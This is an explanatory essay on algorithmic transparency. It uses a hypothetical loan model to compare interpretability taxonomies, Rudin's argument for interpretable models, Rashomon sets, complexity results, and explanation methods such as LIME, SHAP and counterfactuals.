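# Why forms of algorithmic transparency conflict, and how to choose among them

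## What can be made transparent, to whom and to what degree?

Algorithmic transparency is the degree to which a given person can learn what they need to know about how an automated system works, or why it made a particular decision. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska coined the phrase in 2016, writing about the algorithms that decide what digital news services show, but the idea dates from the rise of automated credit scoring in the 1970s. In policy debates, the phrase refers to the broad principle that people who use an algorithm, regulate it or live with its results should be able to see what influences its decisions.

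A developer can act on that principle by keeping a model simple enough to read, explaining its decisions afterwards with a separate method, mapping the computation inside it, or publishing its code and data. People can also read the chain of thought, the text that some language models write before they answer. These forms of transparency give different people different knowledge. Having more of one sometimes means having less of another, and a few of the properties that people ask of explanations cannot coexist.

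### A bank's loan model

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on personal loans. A *model* here is a mathematical rule that turns facts about a case, called *features*, into an output. This model has two features, yearly income and the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of income that goes on repaying existing debts. Its output is a *prediction* of whether the applicant is likely to repay. The rule came from *training* rather than being written by hand. A learning algorithm adjusted the numbers inside the model until its predictions closely fitted records of past loans, each with the borrower's features and whether they repaid. The learning algorithm and the model it produces are both algorithms, and a good deal of confusion about transparency comes from people not saying which they mean.

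The simplest version of the trained model rejects applicants whose debt ratio is above 40%, then rejects any others whose income is below 30,000, and approves the rest. An applicant who earns 40,000 and pays 18,000 a year on her debts has a ratio of 45%, so she fails the first test and the model never applies the income test. But a raise to 45,000, with the same debts, would lower her ratio to 40% and get her the loan. Even with a rule this simple, it is hard to say whether her debts or her income caused the rejection, because the ratio is calculated from income and the two features change together.

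Three people want transparency from this bank. The rejected applicant asks why she did not get the loan and what she could change. An engineer at the bank asks whether the model works properly and where it goes wrong. A regulator asks whether the bank treats all its applicants lawfully. The case is made up but plausible. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features, which in FICO's case include a debt ratio, through a fixed curve.

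### What the bank could disclose

*Transparency of What?* separates four things an organisation can be open about. *Use transparency* covers what the algorithm is for and where the organisation uses it. *Data transparency* covers where the data came from, how the organisation processed it and how good it is. *Model transparency* covers how the model works, and *decision transparency* covers the reasons for a single decision.

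Disclosing one of these can reveal nothing about the others. The bank could publish its two tests, and outsiders still would not know that the training records cover only its past borrowers, so that the model contains no evidence about the kind of applicant the bank always turned away. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, makes the general point that a machine learning system consists of algorithms and data, and that access to only one of them may be of little use. Explainable AI, the research field that supplies most of the technical methods, covers only model and decision transparency. Its methods do not help an applicant who does not know that a model had any part in her rejection.

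A decision can also depend on more than the model. If a loan officer sees the model's prediction and then makes the decision, explaining the model won't settle why the applicant was refused. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) makes this point about hiring software, where the reason a candidate failed depends on the whole process, including its criteria, the competing candidates and human decisions. The paper treats transparency as a relation between a system and the legitimate questions of someone in a particular role. It asks whether the system contains an answer before asking how well that answer is explained.

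### Understanding a model: whole, parts and training

Disclosing a model does not guarantee that anyone understands it. Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a person might.

- **Simulatability.** A person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- **Decomposability.** Each input, each parameter (a number that training has set) and each calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
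- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand the learning algorithm, for instance because they can prove that training will arrive at a single solution.

The last of these terms has a much narrower meaning here than it does in policy. The bank could satisfy it by proving a theorem about its training procedure, without telling the public anything.

The two-line rule is easy to simulate and easy to take apart. Suppose training expands it into a large *decision tree*, which is the same kind of rule with more yes-or-no tests. If each applicant passes through 20 tests, a full tree has 2^20 endpoints, a little over a million. Every test still reads as plain English, so the tree stays decomposable. The engineer can also follow one applicant from top to bottom in a minute or two, but nobody can hold the whole tree in their head. Lipton noticed that a tree can be very large even when each path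 through it is short, and suggested that simulatability may be two properties, one based on the size of the tree and one on the length of a path. The practical remedy is to keep trees short, which is why *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees.

A linear model with 500 terms multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its training is its most transparent aspect, since mathematicians can prove that it converges to a unique solution. Simulating the model by hand is impractical, because at ten seconds per multiplication a person would need nearly an hour and a half for a single applicant. Whether its parts mean anything depends on the terms. "Income" is easy to interpret, but linear models often need hand-built terms that are not, such as "the logarithm of income times the square of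 the debt ratio", to predict as well as a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple connected units. Deep networks tend to use raw features that people recognise, but nobody can guarantee beforehand that their training will work on a new problem. Lipton concludes that the choice between linear and deep models is often a choice between algorithmic transparency and decomposability.

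He also argues that a deep enough tree or a large enough linear model could be less transparent than a compact neural network. This conflicts with the common practice of classifying types of model as either transparent or black boxes. In their survey *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) keep that classification as a convention but acknowledge exceptions. A person can't simulate a model with a very large number of simple rules, but might be able to simulate a neural network with no hidden layers. A model's size seems to matter at least as much to its transparency as its type.

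Weights that look simple can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. The same problem arises at the bank if its model includes both income and debt ratio. At a fixed debt ratio, a higher income means larger debts, so the weight on income does not show the effect of income alone.

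The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has shifted. Belle and Papantonis use the term for understanding how a finished model produces its output, such as by finding the most similar past case and copying its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* explicitly follows Lipton's scheme but, like Belle and Papantonis, applies the term to the path from input to output. Two papers can therefore agree on the facts about a model but rate its "algorithmic transparency" differently.

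### Algorithm, code and run

The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, starts from scientific software and divides transparency differently, into three kinds. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules it uses to turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and input data. For machine learning, Creel's functional transparency covers both the learning algorithm and the learned one, whereas Lipton's "algorithmic transparency" covers only the learning algorithm.

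Creel holds that each of the three can exist without the others, and her cases support this. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey knew their algorithm well, but they found coding errors new to their field when they implemented the same function with two standard software packages and compared the results. In telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons, cosmic rays flip bits in memory and corrupt the data, which reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal. Similarly, in the loan case, if a clerk types the applicant's monthly income into the field for yearly income, the model and the code are both correct, and only a record of that run will show why she failed.

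Neural networks can also have one type of transparency without another. An engineer who has the weights of a small network can trace an applicant's numbers through every unit to the output, but may still not know why that arithmetic amounts to a rejection or how much each unit contributed. Creel counts this as a lack of functional transparency, even if the trace is complete. She makes a related objection to simulatability, that stepping through one path from input to output reveals only that path. In the extreme case, the only path anyone can trace ends immediately in an error message, and it would be odd to call such a program transparent. The million-endpoint tree has a milder version of the same problem.

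Each scale also has degrees. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) calls it unrealistic to expect complete transparency in every respect. A neural network, one of the paper's examples, is transparent in some respects and not in others. Its structure is transparent in that one can write it as a formula. Its design is not, because the number and size of its layers often come from trial and error. Training can also produce many different solutions, so another team usually cannot easily reproduce a particular one.

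### Who is asking

In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define something as transparent to an audience when relevant, understandable information about it is accessible to that audience and sufficient for the audience's purpose. By this definition, we can't say whether a loan model is transparent without specifying the audience and its purpose. They also list three sources of opacity: the owner keeps things secret, the audience lacks the technical knowledge, or the system is too complex even for experts. Publishing the source code removes only the secrecy. Teaching the public more about AI would help with the lack of knowledge, but in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) warn that such a policy can shift the work of scrutiny from companies and authorities to individual users.

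Weller lists eight types of transparency, sorted by who wants them and why. A developer wants to debug the system. A user wants a sense of what it will do in unforeseen circumstances. Someone facing a credit decision or a criminal sentence wants to check that one decision and, if need be, challenge it. An expert such as a regulator wants a detailed trail to audit, particularly after something has gone wrong.

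Two of the eight types mainly serve the company that deploys the system: explanations that keep users comfortable, and explanations that nudge them towards a purchase. Weller therefore separates the *audience* of an explanation from its *beneficiary*. He illustrates why this matters with a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded in 60% of attempts when they gave no reason, 94% when they gave a real one ("I'm in a rush"), and 93% when they gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. Given this result, it is unwise to treat a loan applicant's satisfaction with an explanation as evidence that she has learned anything, although a photocopier queue differs too much from a loan refusal for the experiment to prove that banks could soothe applicants with empty explanations.

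The closest published counterpart to the loan case is in *Transparency for whom?*, where van Nuenen, Ferrer and colleagues describe Denise, a fictional bank customer whom an automated system refuses life insurance. The bank's engineers look for bias in the data, in the modelling and in how the bank uses the system. Her lawyer wants to know whether the decision was justified and which of her personal features went into it. He finds that one was her membership of a Facebook group about access to testing for a cancer gene, which may have served as a proxy for genetic information. Denise wants to know what data the bank had and how it got them, and the technical details only confuse her. Van Nuenen and colleagues describe such needs as sometimes incompatible, but many of the needs in their example are merely different, since the bank could answer Denise, her lawyer and its own engineers separately.

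In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) distinguish the people a system makes decisions about, the general public and commercial competitors, and argue that disclosure should differ by audience. But they also point out that these audiences overlap, since applicants and competitors are members of the public. This limits how far the bank can tailor its disclosures, because anything it tells the public also reaches its competitors.

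In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. The groups had similar ideas of what transparency means and what it should achieve, chiefly accuracy and privacy. They differed more on how well current practice serves them: 28% of users said it reflects their needs very well, against 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The figure for policymakers is the least reliable, because there were few of them and they were recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts. The survey was also about generative AI, and someone refused a loan might answer differently. Still, the result qualifies Weller's picture, in that people may agree on the general aim even if they need quite different information to reach it.

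### Explaining a decision, explaining a model

An *interpretable model*, such as the two-line rule, is simple enough that people can read its workings directly. For other models, a separate method can produce *post-hoc explanations* after training, without changing the model. LIME and Shapley values are two widely used techniques for this. A *local explanation* covers one decision, and a *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The applicant mostly needs a local explanation, but the regulator needs a global one, because a pattern of unlawful treatment may not show in any single case.

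Many local explanations are *feature attributions*, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. An attribution for the applicant might show that her debt ratio lowered her score by 30 points and her income raised it by 5. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps people interpret explanations, and it includes such a chart for credit scores. The chart compares one applicant with an average applicant and shows how far each factor moved the score from a baseline. It does not predict what would happen if the applicant changed those factors, though it is easy to read it that way. An attribution can therefore correctly explain the applicant's score without answering her other question, about what to do next.

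### Three kinds of conflict

People can need different things from transparency without those needs conflicting, as Denise's case shows. When forms of transparency do conflict, they do so in one of three ways.

A **logical incompatibility** means that no method can have both of two properties. Suppose the bank retrains its model on the same records, changing only the random numbers from which training starts, and the old model gives more weight to income while the new one gives more to the debt ratio. A ranking of the features is *faithful* if it matches what each model computes, and *stable* if it stays the same after retraining. A faithful ranking must change between these two models, so it cannot also be stable. The bank has to give up one of the properties or stop insisting on a ranking.

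In a **trade-off**, gaining more of one property means losing some of another. For example, Weller mentions that a more faithful explanation may be harder for its audience to understand and take more of their time. A list of all 500 weights in a linear model describes the model more faithfully than the top three, but hardly any applicant will read it. The bank can choose a length in between, or offer the short list and make the full one available too.

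**Conflicting explanations** arise when two accepted methods contradict each other about the same system. One method might rank the debt ratio as the main cause of the applicant's rejection while another ranks income first, even though both calculations are correct. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, and *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) attributes it to producing explanations independently of one another. Sometimes the contradiction is only apparent. Under the two-line rule, the applicant failed the debt-ratio test, but a raise would still have got her the loan. Both statements are true, because the first says which test she failed and the second says what would have changed the decision.

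## Must a model be simple to be transparent, and what does simplicity cost?

The bank could avoid most contradictory explanations by using an interpretable model, such as the two-line rule, which needs no separate explanation. Or it could train whatever model predicts best, perhaps a neural network or several hundred decision trees combined by vote, and explain its decisions afterwards. Researchers call a model a *black box* if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Explaining a black box is only worth the trouble if it predicts better than a model people can read. The choice therefore depends on how reliable the explanations are and how much accuracy a readable model loses.

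### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should not rely on explained black boxes for decisions such as bail, parole and medical care. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of the black box's behaviour. If the second model always matched the black box, an organisation could use it instead and discard the black box. If it matched 90% of the time, one explanation in ten would be wrong, and the person given one could not tell whether it was wrong. Rudin concludes that nobody can trust such explanations, or a black box understood only through them.

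The bank can easily fix part of the 90% problem by running both models on an applicant's data and withholding the explanation whenever the outputs differ. This does not help with a worse failure that Rudin also describes, in which the imitation matches the model's output but bases it on different information. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, an imitation that uses race can reproduce most of the predictions. A defendant who relied on the imitation for an explanation would then conclude that the model predicted his arrest because he is black, although the model never had his race as an input.

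Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model, with race as one of its features, to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She would rather call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions". That label seems right to me, and a summary is still useful, since a regulator may well want to know that one group gets higher scores even if race is not an input.

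### What a partial explanation can do

Rudin's dilemma applies to explanations that imitate the whole model, but people often need much less. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that an income of 45,000 would have got her the loan. The bank can check this by running the black box again with the new income. If the black box approves the loan, the statement is exactly true, but it cannot replace the black box because it applies only to her.

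Rudin objects that these *counterfactual explanations* are not enough. Several changes might reverse a decision, and the applicant needs the one that is easiest for her. The bank does not know whether she would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job. This is a good reason to give her several explanations, but it does not make any of them false.

Errors in an explanation also matter less to someone who can check them. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists debugging, monitoring and auditing among the uses of explanations, and in all three an expert can treat an explanation as a lead to investigate. In one of Rudin's own examples, researchers noticed that a neural network for reading chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of equipment, not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that even an explained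 black box would have exposed the problem. An engineer who sees a heat map highlight the word can test its effect by covering it and running the network again, without knowing how the network uses it.

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, likewise accept that a simple approximation of a complex model can help experts find systematic bias. But they warn that an approximation can be almost as accurate as the original and still behave very differently on some inputs. The reply to Rudin therefore works for engineers and auditors, who can test what an explanation suggests, but is much weaker for a defendant who has to trust it.

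Some of Rudin's other arguments do not depend on how accurate explanations are. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and she suspects that many do not know this. The tool also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, independently, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A shorter model would have fewer inputs to mistype, and a judge could see what a readable model leaves out.

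### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for data with meaningful features such as income or age. Her technical argument uses the *Rashomon set*, the many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title of Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently, for such cases.

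To define the set, let F be the class of models under consideration and let L(f) be the *loss* of a model f, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the training data. Let f* be the model in F with the lowest loss. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

If the bank's best model misclassifies 12% of past loans and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that misclassifies at most 13%. The bank chooses ε, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends making it as large as the application permits, because a larger set gives the bank more models to choose from. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when the set contains no interpretable model.

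Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, explain why a large set makes this unlikely. They start with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of all the models. Suppose there are 100,000 models and 1% of them are in the Rashomon set. The chance that 526 randomly chosen models are all outside the set is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. They calculate that 526 simple models are enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best of them performs nearly as well as the best model overall. If only 0.1% of the models are in the set, it takes 5,156 simple models.

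Real simple models are not a random sample, so a second theorem uses more realistic conditions. It assumes that every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly. Decision trees illustrate the first condition, because a tree is a kind of staircase, and a staircase with enough steps can approximate any smooth curve. Under these two conditions, a larger Rashomon set can contain more simple models.

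But a model counts as "simple" in the theorem if it belongs to a smaller class, and it may still be too big to read. Semenova and colleagues cite an approximation result whose error bound is proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of steps and d the number of features. With one feature, doubling the steps halves the bound. With ten features, halving it takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many steps. The theorem makes an accurate short model plausible but does not guarantee one, and Semenova and colleagues admit that most of its conditions are hard to verify in practice.

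As an indirect test, they suggest that the bank run several very different learning algorithms. If all of them perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a readable model is worthwhile. Rudin saw this pattern when predicting electrical failures in New York City. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger improvements came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. With a large set, retraining can also produce an equally accurate model that ranks the features differently. Rudin regards this as an advantage, because an expert can pick the most readable model.

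### Three rules for predicting reoffending

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list from CORELS, an algorithm she helped to develop. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- He is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

If no rule applies, the list predicts no arrest. CORELS finds the list that minimises the share of misclassified people plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule is included only if it reduces the error by at least half a percentage point.

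*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares such lists with COMPAS on ProPublica's data. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested on each in turn. The rule lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS averaged 66.0%, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.9 percentage points. The half-point difference is well within the variation between tests, so the two are about equally accurate.

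This is good evidence against buying COMPAS, but weaker evidence that a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without a standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. COMPAS therefore differs from CORELS more in being secret than in being complex. The researchers also trained and tested CORELS on the same Florida dataset, and they had to convert the ten-point COMPAS score into a yes-or-no prediction by counting every score of 5 or more as a yes. Both methods are wrong about a third of the time. If reoffending is hard to predict from such records, a complex model could do little better.

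The rule lists were readable, but like COMPAS they had much higher false positive rates for black people than for white people, even though the published list does not use race. With the list, however, anyone can see which rules produce the disparity and argue about them.

Credit scoring is a case closer to the bank's. In 2018 FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as the explained black boxes.

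### What enforcing simplicity costs

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show why some studies find a cost and others do not. They avoid defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has judged which models in a class are interpretable, and that the learning algorithm must choose among those. The expected error of the chosen model then has two parts:

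error = approximation error + estimation error.

The *approximation error* is the error of the best model in the permitted class. Removing models from the class can never reduce it. The *estimation error* is the extra error from choosing a worse model than that one because the training data are limited and partly misleading. A smaller class often reduces the estimation error, since it contains fewer models that fit the training data by luck.

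As a hypothetical example, suppose the best readable loan model has an error of 10% and the best model of any kind has 8%. With 2,000 past loans, limited data might add 1 percentage point to the readable model's error and 5 to the other's, so the readable model would be more accurate, with an error of 11% against 13%. With two million loans, both additions might be close to zero, and the readable model would be less accurate, with an error of 10% against 8%. The standard worst-case bound on the gap between training error and true error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times more data makes the bound ten times smaller. A bank with a lot of data should therefore worry more than a bank with little about losing accuracy by keeping its model simple.

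The worst-case bound does not predict how a given neural network will perform, because a particular model can do much better than the bound. Dziugaite and colleagues also assume that what counts as interpretable does not depend on the training data, but in practice an analyst may look at the trained model before deciding whether it is readable.

Requiring a simple model can also increase computing time. Consider a rule that approves a loan if the applicant satisfies every condition on at least one of three lists. People can read such a rule, but no efficient algorithm can learn rules of this form in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Learning becomes tractable if the algorithm can instead express the rule as one long list of requirements, each of the form "at least one of these three things is true". Any three-list rule can be rewritten this way, but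 with 20 yes-or-no features there are up to 40^3, or 64,000, possible requirements, so the result could be too long to read. Rudin accepts that interpretable models are often harder to compute, but points out that problems that are hard in theory can be manageable in practice. CORELS found its optimal list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Bertsimas and colleagues propose a way to measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model simpler on a particular dataset. They build a model in small steps, such as changing one weight at a time, and plot the lowest error achievable at each level of interpretability. In one example, they predict average test scores at Californian schools, starting from a linear model that uses only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches. Its mean squared error is 0.122, and the optimum is 0.095. Four steps reduce the error to 0.097: adding the district's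 average income, correcting the weight on lunches, adding the share of English learners and adding spending per pupil. The resulting model achieves over 90% of the possible improvement with four features instead of ten. But the comparison includes only linear models, so it does not show how much a more flexible model could have improved the predictions.

Their method also reveals a conflict within interpretability. In another example, they predict a child's age from height and weight. Making the first step as accurate as possible gives an error of 0.42 after one step and 0.39 after two. Making the final model as accurate as possible gives errors of 1.13 and 0.25. Both models have two weights, so they are equally simple by that measure. The first version is better for someone who reads only the first step, and the second is better for someone who will use the finished model.

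### Tables, images and language

Most evidence that simple models predict almost as well as complex ones comes from *tabular data*, where each row is a case and each column a meaningful feature. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early comparison by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a public collection of datasets. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the application, and it might matter a great deal to a bank with millions of customers.

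Newer interpretable models are more flexible. A *generalized additive model* learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up their values. The bank could plot the curve for income and see, for instance, that the score rises steeply up to 40,000 and then levels off. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes these models as highly interpretable when simple enough, but difficult to interpret when there are more than two possible outcomes.

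Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, evaluated interpretable models, focusing on additive ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes their results as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. It adds that many broader comparisons leave out the best recent interpretable models, which would exaggerate how much performance is lost to simplicity. It classifies additive models as decomposable, meaning that their parts are readable, and reserves "simulatable" for models a person can work through by hand, such as small optimised trees. Good results for additive models therefore show that a model can be decomposable with little loss of performance, but they do not show that this is true of simulatable models.

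Averages over many datasets also do not show how the models will perform on the bank's own data, so the bank has to run the comparison itself. Tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables and then applied to new ones, became prominent in 2025 and 2026, after Kruschel and colleagues first published their comparison, so parity with older black boxes may not extend to them.

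For images, the case is much less settled. The input features are pixels, and a short rule about individual pixels would be useless. Rudin's example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. It adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons it displays are part of the computation. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. However, a deep network still calculates the similarities, so a person can see that the model treats two throats as alike but not why.

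Nobody has built a rule list or an additive model that can do the work of a general-purpose language model, which has billions of weights and takes in fragments of words. Researchers can train sparse networks, in which most connections are zero, but these are only easier to trace, not short. Rudin proposes that organisations should not deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. That rule would therefore matter in credit scoring but have almost no effect on chatbots.

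### Easier to explain, but for which question?

So far, a simple model has meant one with few or readable parts. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) instead measure simplicity by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's decisions. They compare linear models, neural networks and *free binary decision diagrams*, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. All the models use yes-or-no features.

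| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the unknown facts lead to a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

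*P* means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes the problem manageable. Nobody knows an efficient general method for problems with the other labels, and most researchers believe none exists. *NP-complete* problems are the hardest of those where a computer can quickly check a solution showing that the answer is yes, and *coNP-complete* problems are the hardest of those where it can quickly check a counterexample showing that the answer is no. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are probably harder than either, and *#P-complete* problems involve counting all the solutions instead of finding one.

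A scorecard shows why linear models do well on some of these questions. Suppose the bank gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for no missed payments, 2 for savings and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 7. An applicant with only savings and a home has 3 points. To find the smallest change that would get her approved, the computer starts with the missing item worth the most points, a steady job, which alone would bring her to 7. To find the smallest set of facts that guarantees her rejection, it starts with the same item. Without a job she can reach at most 6 points, so that fact alone is enough.

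Counting the combinations that lead to approval is harder. If the bank knows only that someone has a steady job, there are eight combinations of the other three facts, and five of them lead to approval. With 60 unknown facts there are 2^60 combinations, and for linear models in general there is no known shortcut to the exact count. In a decision tree, each endpoint covers a known number of combinations, so the computer adds up those numbers for the endpoints that lead to approval.

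But the smallest set of facts that guarantees a result is hard to find for a tree. The tests along an applicant's path always guarantee her result, so a path of 20 tests provides a valid reason with 20 facts. A much shorter reason may exist, but finding the shortest is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. Linear models are therefore easier to explain than trees for this question and harder for another, so neither type is more interpretable overall.

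Every question in the table is harder to answer for neural networks than for decision diagrams, and all but the counting question are harder than for linear models. Linear models also have an advantage in counting that the table does not show. A computer can efficiently approximate the count for a linear model, or find it exactly if the weights are modest whole numbers, as on the scorecard. Under standard assumptions, it can do neither for neural networks in general. Depth seems to matter too. With some limits on the precision of the weights and a further assumption about complexity, Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

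*Even-if Explanations* (2024) adds questions about changes that would have made no difference. An answer might be "even if you had owned a home, we would have rejected you". These questions, too, are easier to answer for linear models and decision diagrams than for neural networks.

These results qualify Rudin's dilemma. Exact answers about a black box do exist, but there may be no efficient way to find them. The results describe the worst case in a class of models, so a particular network may still be easy to analyse. They also measure a computer's effort rather than a person's. A tree with a million endpoints gets the same label as a tree with four, because computing time is measured relative to the model's size. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability.

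The difficulty can also depend on whether the explanation covers one decision or all of them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a class of models more locally interpretable for a given type of explanation if the local version is strictly easier to compute than the global one, and more globally interpretable if the reverse is true. Under the bank's two-line rule, a debt ratio of 45% is enough to explain one applicant's rejection, but the debt ratio alone doesn't determine every applicant's result, because anyone at or below 40% still has to pass the income test.

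The gap can be much wider in a larger model. Rudin describes a credit model made of several hundred rules, any one of which is enough to reject an applicant. The bank can give a rejected applicant a complete and accurate reason by showing her one rule she met, such as having a recent late payment and a high percentage of late accounts. A regulator checking whether the bank treats people lawfully would have to go through all the rules.

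## Why do explanation methods disagree about the same decision?

A bank that keeps a black-box model must choose a method for explaining its decisions, and two reputable methods can give the same rejected applicant different reasons. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanation are three of the best-known methods. All three run the model on altered versions of the applicant's data, without needing access to the model's internals, but they differ in which alterations they try and what they calculate from the outputs.

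### Three methods, step by step

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the black box with a simple model, but only near the one case it explains. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure, which for a loan applicant would go roughly like this:

1. The bank makes several thousand altered copies of her record, changing some features at random in each.
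2. It runs the black box on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with the copy's distance from her real record.
4. It fits a short linear model to the weighted results and reports that model's coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, if f is the black box, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))².

L is the infidelity, the squared gap between the two models summed over all the copies z, with each copy weighted by π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²). D(z) is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to zero for up to K features and to infinity for more.

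The result shows the applicant which features matter to the model among cases like hers. Such explanations can also be very useful to an engineer. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. But the choice of σ determines which cases count as like hers. Under the bank's two-line rule, an applicant with a debt ratio of 45% fails the first test. If σ is so small that almost every copy has a ratio above 40%, the model rejects them all, and LIME assigns no importance to any feature.

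Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features in total, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. There is an easier way to read this. Reveal the applicant's features one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when feature i appears, and average that movement over every possible order. The shares add up to the difference between her score and the average score, a property usually called *efficiency* or *completeness*. So a Shapley value is an answer to an accounting question: how much of her distance from the average belongs to each feature?

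In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the popular SHAP method on this formula and proved that LIME's regression would produce Shapley values with a particular set of weights. LIME gives more weight to copies that differ little from the original, whereas the Shapley weights are equally large for copies that keep only one of her real values and copies that change only one. The two methods can therefore run the same regression on the same copies and produce different numbers.

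A counterfactual explanation, such as telling the applicant that an income of 45,000 would have got her the loan, describes the nearest input with another outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for the altered record x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the real record, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. The applicant learns what would have changed the decision, and nothing about how much each feature contributed.

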